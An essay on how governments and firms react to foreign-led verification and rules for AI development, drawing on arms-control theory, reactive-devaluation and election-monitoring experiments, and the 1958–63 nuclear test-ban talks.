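# How governments and companies see foreign-led checks and rules, and what this does to cooperation on AI safety

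## Verification, rules and the charge of foreign intrusion

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence that another is keeping a commitment. Examples include satellite photographs, on-site inspections, interviews with staff, and hardware that reports on its own use. Governments that want to limit dangerous work on artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem that arms negotiators faced earlier with warships and missiles, because each side wants proof of the other's restraint but is reluctant to give proof of its own. The proof often has to come through outsiders. A check is foreign-led if it is designed, staffed or mainly run by another state, a group of states, or an international body that the party concerned does not control. A norm regime, meaning a set of shared rules or standards of conduct with some body that writes or interprets them, can be foreign-led in the same way.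 Officials who dislike these arrangements often describe the outsiders as political intruders, and that description can determine whether a government joins.

Strong oversight is unusual even for weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of when rival states agree to limit their arms, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found four levels of oversight, the strongest being verification by an independent body. Forty per cent of the weapons those treaties regulate have no oversight.

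### What outsiders may ask for

The mildest request in AI is for an incident notice, in which a company or government tells a foreign counterpart that a system has caused serious harm or nearly did. The notice reveals a failure and, if it is detailed enough to be useful, the weakness that led to it. A published safety policy, which states the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them, gives away little of technical value, but outsiders can use it to judge the developer's conduct for years afterwards.

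Testing models before release goes further, because the tester learns what a model can do, including anything dangerous, before the public does. The tester is often an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models or represents its country in talks on their risks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three difficulties: confirming that the tester has the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and designing tests that measure something worth knowing. Security matters because an in-depth test may need access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

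Another possible rule would require developers to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. The declaration itself reveals the run's timing and scale, but checking it requires much more information. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a hypothetical agreement of this kind between the United States and China. A monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic, details of the training work itself, and data on how the chips are connected and how heavily they are used. From these it could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. Even a series of summary reports might reveal when and how often a laboratory runs experiments. Governments also have to consider what a rival's future AI systems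 could infer from stored records that look harmless today.

Chip location checks track the specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Scher and Thiergart describe two methods. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, or each chip can report roughly where it is, for instance by timing its exchanges with servers around the world. Remote reporting might reveal only a general area, but even that may be more than an army will accept. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armed forces which regard these chips as part of their strength will not want a rival to know where all of them are. That knowledge could help someone plan a cyber attack, even in peacetime.

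Inspection of data centres is the most intrusive request. Inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a practice used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, in which inspectors compare a building with its declared design. Here, the aim is to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. The paper also includes searches for undeclared clusters, using satellite and infrared images to identify suspect sites. Inspectors inside a facility see its layout, its guards and whatever else it houses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore leaves trial inspections to the fifth phase of its plan and would limit them to the largest clusters.

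This order is rough, since a chip that reports its location remotely may expose less than a thorough model test does. But there is steady pressure towards more intrusive checks because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a state can easily show that it has something but can hardly show that it has no hidden laboratory. Inspectors who have confirmed every declared site therefore still have a reason to ask for access to another. They can reduce the doubt by accounting for a known stock of chips, because computing time used for permitted work is not available for forbidden work, though secret chip production would make this accounting unreliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may also have to watch fairly small data centres, because developers can spread one training run over many sites.

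### Four objections

Governments and companies resist these requests on four different grounds, which public argument tends to run together.

- The intrusion objection is the claim that a check or rule serves the political ends of the outsiders who run it. Iraq kept United Nations weapons inspectors away from its most sensitive sites because, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, it expected Washington to use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
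- The confidentiality objection is the claim that a check would expose military or commercial secrets, whoever runs it and whatever their motives. In the 1990s, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.
- The exclusion objection is the claim that rules are illegitimate because the parties they bind had no part in writing them. To take an invented case, ten rich countries agree on a licence for advanced models and then demand that an eleventh, which they never invited, enforce it.
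- The unverifiability objection is the claim that an agreement is worthless because nobody could detect the other side's cheating. Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests could argue, as Daley recounts, that a cheat might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity.

Each concern calls for a different remedy. A government that distrusts whoever the inspectors work for may accept different inspectors. One that fears for its secrets needs managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits such as shrouded equipment or restricted routes. A government that was excluded wants a seat and a vote when the rules are made, and one that expects cheating to go undetected wants more evidence. A remedy for one concern may not address another. An inspector from a neutral country sees as much of a drug company's production line as an American does, and a vote on the rules does not help anyone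 find a hidden data centre.

Addressing one objection to an agreement can strengthen another, and Daley thinks that in AI this happens in a loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology does not clearly help, because software that can identify a forbidden training run can also reveal information about permitted ones.

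Using third-party inspectors also has limits. Coe and Vaynman consider a monitor that would see everything but report only whether the state was complying. In principle, this would address both the fear of spying and the demand for proof. But one side may suspect the monitor of hiding evidence of cheating, while the other suspects that its adversary has agents on the staff. The second suspicion has some basis, since the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq.

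### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the access that shows a state's compliance also exposes its weaknesses, which the inspecting side may exploit. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could calm that fear by letting the other side inspect.

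They put this into a model with two states. State B may arm in secret. State A may respond with war or with arms of its own, or the two may strike a deal in which B refrains and A offers B better terms. B can stay closed, which leaves A with only its own intelligence, or open itself to monitoring. Let τ stand for the chance that A detects B's arming. For a deal to hold, τ must be at least some minimum, τ_min, or B will find cheating worth the risk. But opening up also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. Above some level, τ_max, A would gain more from using what it has learned than from keeping its word. If A's own intelligence already reaches τ_min, the two can make a deal with no inspections. Otherwise a deal is possible only when

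τ_min ≤ τ_max.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could raise τ as far as they needed. The obstacle to agreement is the military information that inspections reveal along with the evidence. The size of this obstacle depends on how closely inspectors must look and on which other secrets are kept at the same site. Small, quickly made or dual-use items need close inspection, which is less risky for a civilian factory in a country with a free press than for a weapons plant in a closed one.

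The years between the world wars show both halves of the argument. Battleships took years to build and were impossible to hide, so the great powers could limit them in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies needed inspection, because a commercial aircraft factory could switch to making bombers and conscripts could fill new divisions. Britain refused to accept inspection. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing. Ministers worried especially that France, a friendly power, might stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it if it saw "the bareness of the cupboard".

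Coe and Vaynman also trace the trade-off in Iraq after 1990 and in the Cold War. Together with the interwar years, these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much a better inspection scheme would have saved. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks win the domestic argument because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks. This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves open how much proof the hawks should need. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that instruments can reduce doubt but politicians decide how much of the remaining doubt to tolerate. In a later book, Vaynman also gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that upheaval in a rival state can make its old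 enemies unsure of its intentions and so willing to risk an agreement if it comes with heavy monitoring.

Harack and colleagues say the severity of the trade-off for AI depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much of it falls outside the agreement's scope, and how much the other side's spies already know. A large training cluster is fairly easy to detect because it uses a lot of power, needs cooling and relies on a narrow supply chain. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so in this respect AI looks more like biotechnology than missile silos. Engineers have proposed methods that would reveal little beyond whether a party is complying, though Daley considers it conjecture that they would withstand a hostile state.

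### A condition for joining

One can put these considerations into a single inequality. A government gains by joining when

d·V > R + L + S.

V is the value to the government of the others' restraint, and d is the chance that the checks secure that restraint. R is what the government loses by restraining itself, and L is what it loses from leaked information. S is the sovereignty loss, meaning what it loses, at home or abroad, by letting outsiders judge or constrain its conduct.

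As an invented example, let V = 100, d = 0.6, R = 30 and L = 15. The expected benefit, dV, is 60. If S = 5, R + L + S is 50 and the government joins. If S = 20, the sum is 65 and it refuses, even though the danger, the technology and the other side's honesty are the same in both cases. The tipping point is S = 15, so a modest change in how an agreement looks to a parliament or a party congress can lead the government to refuse one that is otherwise worth having.

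In this example, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off means that closer inspection can raise both d and L. For the government that refuses at S = 20, raising d to 0.7 through closer inspection increases the benefit to 70, which exceeds the costs of 65. But if the closer inspection also raises L from 15 to 25, the costs rise to 75 and the government still refuses.

V can also change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that states accepted IAEA inspections, which they might otherwise have found costly or an affront to sovereignty, because they believed so strongly in the danger of nuclear war. Finke assumes the same holds for AI. In the invented example, raising V to 120 raises the benefit to 72, which is enough for the reluctant government to join even though its sovereignty cost is still 20. A right to withdraw lowers the other side of the inequality, because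 states give up less if they can leave when their view of the risk changes. For an agreement limiting the computation used in training, Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

The four objections fit the terms fairly well. Unverifiability lowers d, confidentiality raises L, and exclusion raises S. Intrusion raises S and often L too, because a hostile inspector can do more harm with the same secret. None of the four corresponds to R, but a government may refuse simply because it does not want to restrain itself. Daley notes that a country which expects its lead in AI to become lasting has little reason to accept monitoring that would weaken that lead. If R is 50 in the example, the costs exceed 60 even when S is zero, so changing the inspectors will not help. Such a government has good reason to talk about sovereignty instead, because admitting that it wants to stay ahead would look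 bad.

### Perception or pretext

It matters, then, whether a government that complains of intrusion means it. Three comparisons help.

Comparing a government's reactions to the same check under different sponsors can help show what it objects to. If it rejects an inspection from a rival but accepts the identical one from a neutral body, it objects to the sponsor. If it rejects both, it objects to the check itself or to the restraint being verified. In the early 1980s, in talks with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet visitors would see too much. Since the scheme was American, their objection was almost purely about confidentiality. The comparison is imperfect, however, because sponsors differ in what they could do with the information.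 A government that turns away only its rival's inspectors may resent the rival's authority, or it may have sensible concerns about spying.

Private statements are a second source of evidence. In captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, he and his senior officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had no foreign audience, so their fear is hard to dismiss as a show. Senior American officials had read Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Private records can also count against an objector. Soviet leaders came to believe in the 1980s that their generals opposed inspection largely to conceal waste and incompetence. The Soviet state had a real concern for secrecy, and the generals were using it as cover against their own superiors. Such evidence usually comes to light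 long after the negotiators could have used it.

The third comparison is between a government's stated grievance and its conduct after the others have resolved it. If a government asked for protection of its secrets, received it and then signed, that is some evidence of good faith, while promptly finding a new grievance is evidence against it. Daley expects that in disputes over AI, some demands for better detection will expose real defects and others will be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

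But this evidence should be read with care, because a concession on one point can offset a loss on another. In the inequality's example with S = 20, managed access that cuts L from 15 to 8 brings the costs down to 58, and the government joins although its grievance about sovereignty is unchanged. A government that stays out after a concession may have had two sincere objections, only one of which was answered.

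A sincere objection can still be wrong, since leaders can honestly fear a plot that does not exist. A pretext may also rest on a true fact. For example, hiding nuclear tests in underground cavities was a real method, but opponents of a test ban could still exaggerate the risk by assuming the most favourable conditions for cheating.

### The possible responses

A government that faces a foreign-led check or set of rules can join, join with conditions, refuse, or substitute. Joining outright is easiest where the checks require little access, as in the naval treaties. Conditions can lower L or S while keeping most of d. According to Coe and Vaynman, the nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States and other powers allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where high explosives had reportedly been tested. Critics called this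 exclusion a gap, but without it Iran might have had to reveal targets to a possible attacker, and there might have been no agreement.

Britain's attitude to arms inspectors between the wars is an example of refusal. Substitution means founding or backing a different regime with a similar stated purpose. The founder helps to write the rules and choose the inspectors, so S may fall close to zero. But it risks losing V, because the states whose restraint it most wants may stay outside. With S at zero and the invented values of d, R and L from above, joining the new body is worthwhile only if it offers restraint worth more than 75. A government that founds a body few of its rivals will ever join probably wants something other than their restraint, such as influence over the countries that do join.

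## Experiments on whether a proposal's foreign source changes its reception

Governments rarely receive the same inspection scheme from two different sponsors, but psychologists and political scientists can test the effect of a proposal's source in experiments. They show several groups the same proposal, tell each group that it came from a different source, and compare the responses. If the researchers assign people to groups at random, a large difference between the groups is almost certainly due to the named source.

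### Missile cuts and peace plans

In 1988 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea of reactive devaluation, which means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. In the first experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When the plan was attributed to President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

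The analysts provide a baseline for separating loyalty to Reagan from suspicion of Gorbachev. Compared with that baseline, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so suspicion accounts for most of the 46-point gap. But pedestrians who agree to answer questions are not a representative sample of a country, and these figures measure whether people thought the plan was fair, not whether they wanted their government to sign it.

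*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies that used real peace plans during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a plan written by Israel lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. The third examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on the supposed author. For example, a hypothetical clause on "security arrangements" might look like a sensible precaution if one's own side wrote it, but like a licence for occupation if the enemy did. If devaluation works this way, more precise drafting might reduce it.

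The second study also showed that a proposal from one's own government can meet the same suspicion as a foreign one. Jewish hawks who were told that the proposal came from a dovish Israeli government thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary. Israeli Arabs also saw that proposal as bad for their side, but Jewish doves did not. A government that negotiates an agreement on AI may therefore face domestic opponents who distrust its role in writing the agreement as much as the foreign side's.

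People can devalue a proposal even when its source is not hostile. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008) describes reactive devaluation as a tendency to think less of a concession once someone has offered it, especially if that person is an adversary. Students at Stanford University judged plans for withdrawing the university's investments from apartheid South Africa, and they valued the plans more highly as hypothetical options than after the university had announced its choice. Since a university is not normally an enemy of its students, a neutral sponsor might remove only part of the effect.

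An adversary's approval of a proposal also seems to reduce support for it less than an adversary's authorship does. In the spring of 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a peace agreement negotiated by unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations. They asked each person to imagine that polls showed most Israelis supporting the accords, that polls showed most opposing them, or that no information was available, and to imagine one of the same three situations for Palestinians. Among people who imagined that most Israelis supported the accords, 57 per cent said they would vote for them, compared with 39 per cent of those who imagined that most were opposed. Imagined Palestinian opinion made no detectable difference.

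Respondents were somewhat more willing to vote yes when opinion on the two sides matched (55 per cent, against 46 per cent when it did not), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Matching opinion also made them think the accords were more likely to work. Even when they imagined majorities on both sides opposing the accords, 52 per cent said they would vote for them. However, the survey was a weak test of hostility, because each version had only about 50 respondents and the imaginary Palestinian poll barely changed their beliefs about Palestinian opinion, moving the average from 3.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

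### When it is reasonable to mark down a rival's offer

These results do not prove that anyone was irrational. People usually offer what suits them, so an offer from a rival is evidence about its own contents. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the correction:

odds that the plan is fair, given the offer = prior odds × P(offer | fair) / P(offer | slanted)

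P(offer | fair) is the chance that the rival would make this offer if the plan were fair, and P(offer | slanted) is the chance that it would if the plan favoured the rival.

The percentages from the American survey count people, but they can also illustrate how one person's confidence might change. A person who is 80 per cent sure the plan is fair when it is attributed to the analysts, but 44 per cent sure when it is attributed to Gorbachev, has lowered the odds from 4 to 1 to about 0.79 to 1, a roughly fivefold drop. That is the correct adjustment for someone who thinks a Soviet leader would be five times as likely to make the offer if it favoured Moscow as if it were fair. An American pedestrian in the 1980s, with no means of comparing the two arsenals, could reasonably have believed that.

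Readers should discount a foreign proposal less as they learn to judge its terms directly. An engineer who has tested a chip that reports its own location knows much more about it than they could infer from the maker's nationality, though that nationality is still a reason to test for hidden functions. Later researchers have cited the Israeli experiments as evidence that people devalue an adversary's offer even when its terms are hardly ambiguous. If so, mistrust of the author's motives does not easily justify the whole effect.

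A second mistake is to assume that whatever helps a rival must hurt oneself. The American congressman Floyd Spence made this mistake about SALT, the strategic arms talks with Moscow. He thought, sensibly, that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own interest, but he also thought that such a treaty could not be in America's interest. That second belief rules out every agreement in advance, including one that saves both sides the cost of an arms race.

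A rival's authorship of a verification scheme deserves attention because a government that drafts inspection rules knows where its own sensitive work takes place and can write rules that miss it. If it proposes to inspect only data centres above a certain size, the other side should ask what it does in smaller ones. This risk is a stronger reason to look for gaps and propose amendments than to reject inspection altogether. If the other side rejected every offer as a trick and treated every refusal as hostility, the rival would have no way to show good faith.

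### Foreign monitors and foreign critics

Election observers resemble inspectors more closely than peace plans do, because they enter a country, look for cheating and publish a verdict. Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, argue that observers can make an election more credible to local people, but only if those people think the observers can detect fraud and are unbiased in looking for it. People who object to foreign checks as intrusive tend to merge these two questions of competence and motive.

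For their later book, *Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), Bush and Prather surveyed citizens about elections in Tunisia in 2014, the United States in 2016, 2018 and 2020, and Georgia in 2018. The surveys included experiments that measured the effect of reading short passages about foreign actors. Bush and Prather found that learning international monitors were present did not by itself increase trust in elections in any of the three countries. Positive reports from monitors produced more trust than negative ones in Tunisia and the United States, but the effect was fairly modest, and there was no evidence of it in Georgia.

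Monitors' effects vary around this average. *Intervener Identity* (Bush and Prather, 2022) shows that monitors whom people saw as capable and unbiased made elections more credible in Tunisia and the United States. In Georgia, where most people were already fairly certain about their election, such monitors had this effect only among people with real doubts. In Tunisia, the monitors who met both conditions came from the Arab League, a regional body to which Tunisia belongs, so being foreign did not always count against a monitor.

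These comparisons are less clean than the ones with missile cuts, because people who see a monitoring body's name also respond to its reputation, including its past conduct and its members' interests. People may also believe a weak monitor and doubt a strong one, so their trust doesn't prove that a monitor is accurate. For AI, skill and perceived impartiality could conflict. The people best able to test an advanced model often work in countries whose companies compete to build such models, so an inspectorate chosen purely for its skill might look biased to everyone else. In the earlier inequality, better inspectors could raise both the chance of detecting a breach and the sovereignty cost.

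Research on human rights criticism suggests that governments and citizens react more harshly when the critic is a rival. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that criticism is more effective between friendly states, but that states more readily criticise their adversaries, who are likelier to respond with defiance. In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones draws on Chinese state media and survey experiments in China to argue that the Chinese Communist Party censors much of the news about foreign pressure but publicises some of it, because criticism that looks like a hostile attack on China can make citizens defensive and less receptive to the complaint. The backlash against a foreign-led AI agreement may be weaker, because China could gain restraint by others in return, whereas human rights critics ask a government to change how it treats its own people.

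Gruffydd-Jones's argument also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because they take people's view of an outsider as given. Governments try to change that view. According to *Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper on election observation, incumbents whom observers accuse of misconduct often question the observers' motives and cite favourable verdicts from politically friendly monitoring bodies. Officials who cite public distrust as a reason to refuse foreign inspectors may have helped create that distrust.

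No one appears to have published an experiment in which people judge the same AI treaty or inspection scheme under different sponsors. The closest substitutes are probably the missile survey for treaty proposals and the election studies for inspections. A direct test would need to vary the proposer and the inspector separately. For example, four groups could read about the same proposal, attributed to either the United States or China, with inspectors from either the United States or a neutral country. Researchers should also ask participants what they expect to go wrong, to separate fear of spying from resentment at taking instructions.

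Until someone runs such a test, ordinary polls on AI treaties need careful reading. A question that doesn't say who proposed the treaty is like the version of the missile survey with the anonymous analysts, and support may fall once people learn that a rival wrote the treaty.

### From citizens to governments

Negotiators can learn more about a proposal than pedestrians can, because they have specialists to work through the terms and can ask the other side questions. On 15 January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 in three stages, the first of which would halve strategic nuclear weapons over five to eight years. In an interview published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a participant on the American side recalled that Reagan had to decide whether to dismiss the offer as propaganda or answer it in detail. Reagan chose to answer, and officials drafted a reply to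 "smoke out" whether Moscow was serious.

Like the pedestrians, the American officials were suspicious of the offer because of its source, but they could test their suspicion. The offer led to a summit in Reykjavik that October. According to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the meeting produced no concrete outcome but gave new energy to the arms talks. The episode shows that a government can doubt an adversary's motives and still examine its proposal, though one case cannot show that leaders are generally less prone to reactive devaluation than citizens.

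Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their doubts. Bland and Ross separate psychological barriers to agreement from tactical ones, such as bluffing and delaying to win a larger share of the gains. A negotiator who calls a rival's inspection scheme a spying operation may win better terms, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing by pretending to dislike a missile plan. Experiments on citizens measure what people think of a proposal, so they cannot show how much of a government's public objection is bargaining.

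These experiments are more informative about domestic consent. In the United States a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators answer to voters who may know little about an agreement beyond who proposed it. Leaders in a one-party state face no such vote, though they still need support from the army, the security services and senior party members. Bland and Ross, drawing on their work with the parties in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, stress that peacemakers must win over the wider public on each side and reduce opposition from hardliners. They also warn that if the process feels humiliating, a weaker party may respond coolly to a deal brokered by a powerful third party, even if the deal would leave it better off. Their evidence comes from practitioners' experience, not controlled experiments, but it suggests that even a neutral sponsor can provoke resentment.

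A leader may be able to use a proposal's authorship to overcome domestic opposition. The National Security Archive traces Gorbachev's 1986 plan to a draft by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. Gorbachev saw the plan as a bold way to revive stalled talks with Reagan. According to his aide Andrei Grachev, he also "trapped" his own military by adopting it, because the generals could hardly oppose deep cuts that their own side had proposed.

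## Arms inspections and the charge of spying: the Soviet Union and Iraq

For most of the forty years before Gorbachev's 1986 plan, Soviet governments treated foreign inspectors as spies. The charge of spying dominated their 1958–1963 talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. Declassified records and Khrushchev's memoirs let us compare what the leaders claimed in those talks with what they knew.

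### Why a test ban needed inspectors

Public alarm about radioactive fallout led the three governments to negotiate. Monitors could detect most kinds of test from far away, because an explosion in the air gives off debris, sound and radio waves, and one in the ocean sends sound through the water. But a test deep enough underground to trap its debris leaves only seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes produce those too. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the science behind a comprehensive test ban treaty, estimates that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the first fully contained American underground test.

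In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to police a nuclear test ban. They accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at at least some stations should first move down. This method works only if the instruments can detect the first movement, which is hard when the signal is faint. The readings are also easy to fake. Western delegates pointed out that swapping a few wires would make a push look like a pull, so they would not rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

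The number of stations needed depended on the smallest test they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 land stations, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent, and estimates ranged from 20 visits a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

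The experts had underground signals from only one nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. The American Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed this to 3,700 after scientists protested. After formal negotiations began, new American data suggested that the Geneva report had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. The data were misleading, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), but they strengthened the American case for inspections while the treaty's terms were still being negotiated.

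### Why Moscow called inspection espionage

The Soviet objection to inspections was older than the problem with seismology. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would take control of atomic energy before America gave up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban first and controls afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the same disagreement through the next four decades. Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while Soviet officials thought that inspecting weapons nobody had agreed to destroy was spying.

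Some American proposals gave Soviet leaders reason to see inspection as spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower suggested that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, to reduce the fear of surprise attack. American leaders did fear such an attack, but SIPRI points out that the US Strategic Air Command also had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate target lists, which the photographs would have supplied. In the test-ban talks, too, Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, shortly before a summit in Paris at which the leaders might have settled the number of inspections.

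Khrushchev was still angry about the flight two years later. In the National Security Archive's *Minutes of the Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1962), he complains that Eisenhower had claimed a right to send spy planes over Soviet territory. The ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, was disappointed that Moscow had rejected an American plan for wider disarmament, apparently without studying it. The plan would have divided the country into zones and opened only some of them to inspection at each stage, to protect Soviet secrets. Khrushchev replied that the Americans already knew roughly where his missiles were, so they would choose the zones that contained them.

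A neutral inspectorate would not have satisfied Khrushchev. He told Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 that there was no such thing as a neutral person. The Soviets wanted three people to run the monitoring system jointly, instead of a single administrator. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev complained that the American scheme would subject his country's defence "to the will of a third party".

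Khrushchev later gave another reason in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". After years of boasting about Soviet missiles, he was hiding weakness, as British ministers had when they refused inspection between the wars. An honest inspector could have exposed that weakness as easily as a spy. His complaint about American motives therefore overlapped with an ordinary confidentiality objection, which he could not state in public without revealing the weakness.

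### Three inspections or seven

The gap between the two sides narrowed a good deal before the talks on a complete ban failed. The table shows how many inspections a year each side would accept.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every unidentified event | Subject to a Soviet veto |
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
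| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Sets the issue aside | None |

When Moscow withdrew its offer of two or three inspections in 1961, it claimed that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. Moscow returned to that number after a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, but he insisted that eight to ten was the only figure he had mentioned. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to accept what he took to be the American offer.

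In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected the number of inspections and tried to answer the charge of spying. He would accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, as long as inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and examine a limited area around it. He also offered to arrange terms for investigating suspicious events near sensitive military installations. These proposals amounted to managed access, though he did not use the term. In his reply, Khrushchev accepted changes to the siting of two automatic seismic stations but did not raise the number of inspections. He wrote that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had conceded it only to get an agreement.

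Khrushchev therefore believed he had given up a principle and the Americans had responded by asking for more. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the leaders, reports that a Soviet official told him Khrushchev was sure three inspections and three automatic stations would fully meet the American requirement. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* describes Khrushchev as feeling betrayed, and Cousins found him still angry and suspicious in April 1963.

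That July, Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow for a last round of talks. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened by refusing even a single inspection. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, which in an inspection would mean escorts, the usual remedy for fear of spying. Khrushchev rejected this too, answering that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

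Yet at the same meeting he offered to accept Western inspectors at railway junctions, airfields and ports within agreed zones, if Soviet inspectors could work on Western territory. The inspectors would warn of troops massing for a surprise attack and would not visit missile bases. His objection to foreign inspectors evidently depended on where they would go and on what Moscow would get in return.

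The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the air, in space and underwater, which the United States had first suggested in 1959. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev had other reasons to want the limited treaty, and Harriman thought one was to isolate China, which was determined to test. The talks took 12 days, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers carried on testing underground.

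### How much verification is enough

The difference between three inspections and seven can be put in terms of the chance of catching a cheat. Burr and Montford explain the earlier American figure of 20 as a sample of one-fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose a cheat hides m tests among N unidentified events, and inspectors visit k of these events at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test is

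1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If N is 100 and there is one hidden test, three inspections give a 3 per cent chance, seven give 7 per cent and 20 give 20 per cent. With ten hidden tests, the chances rise to about 27, 53 and 90 per cent. Real inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious events, though they might also visit the right place and find nothing.

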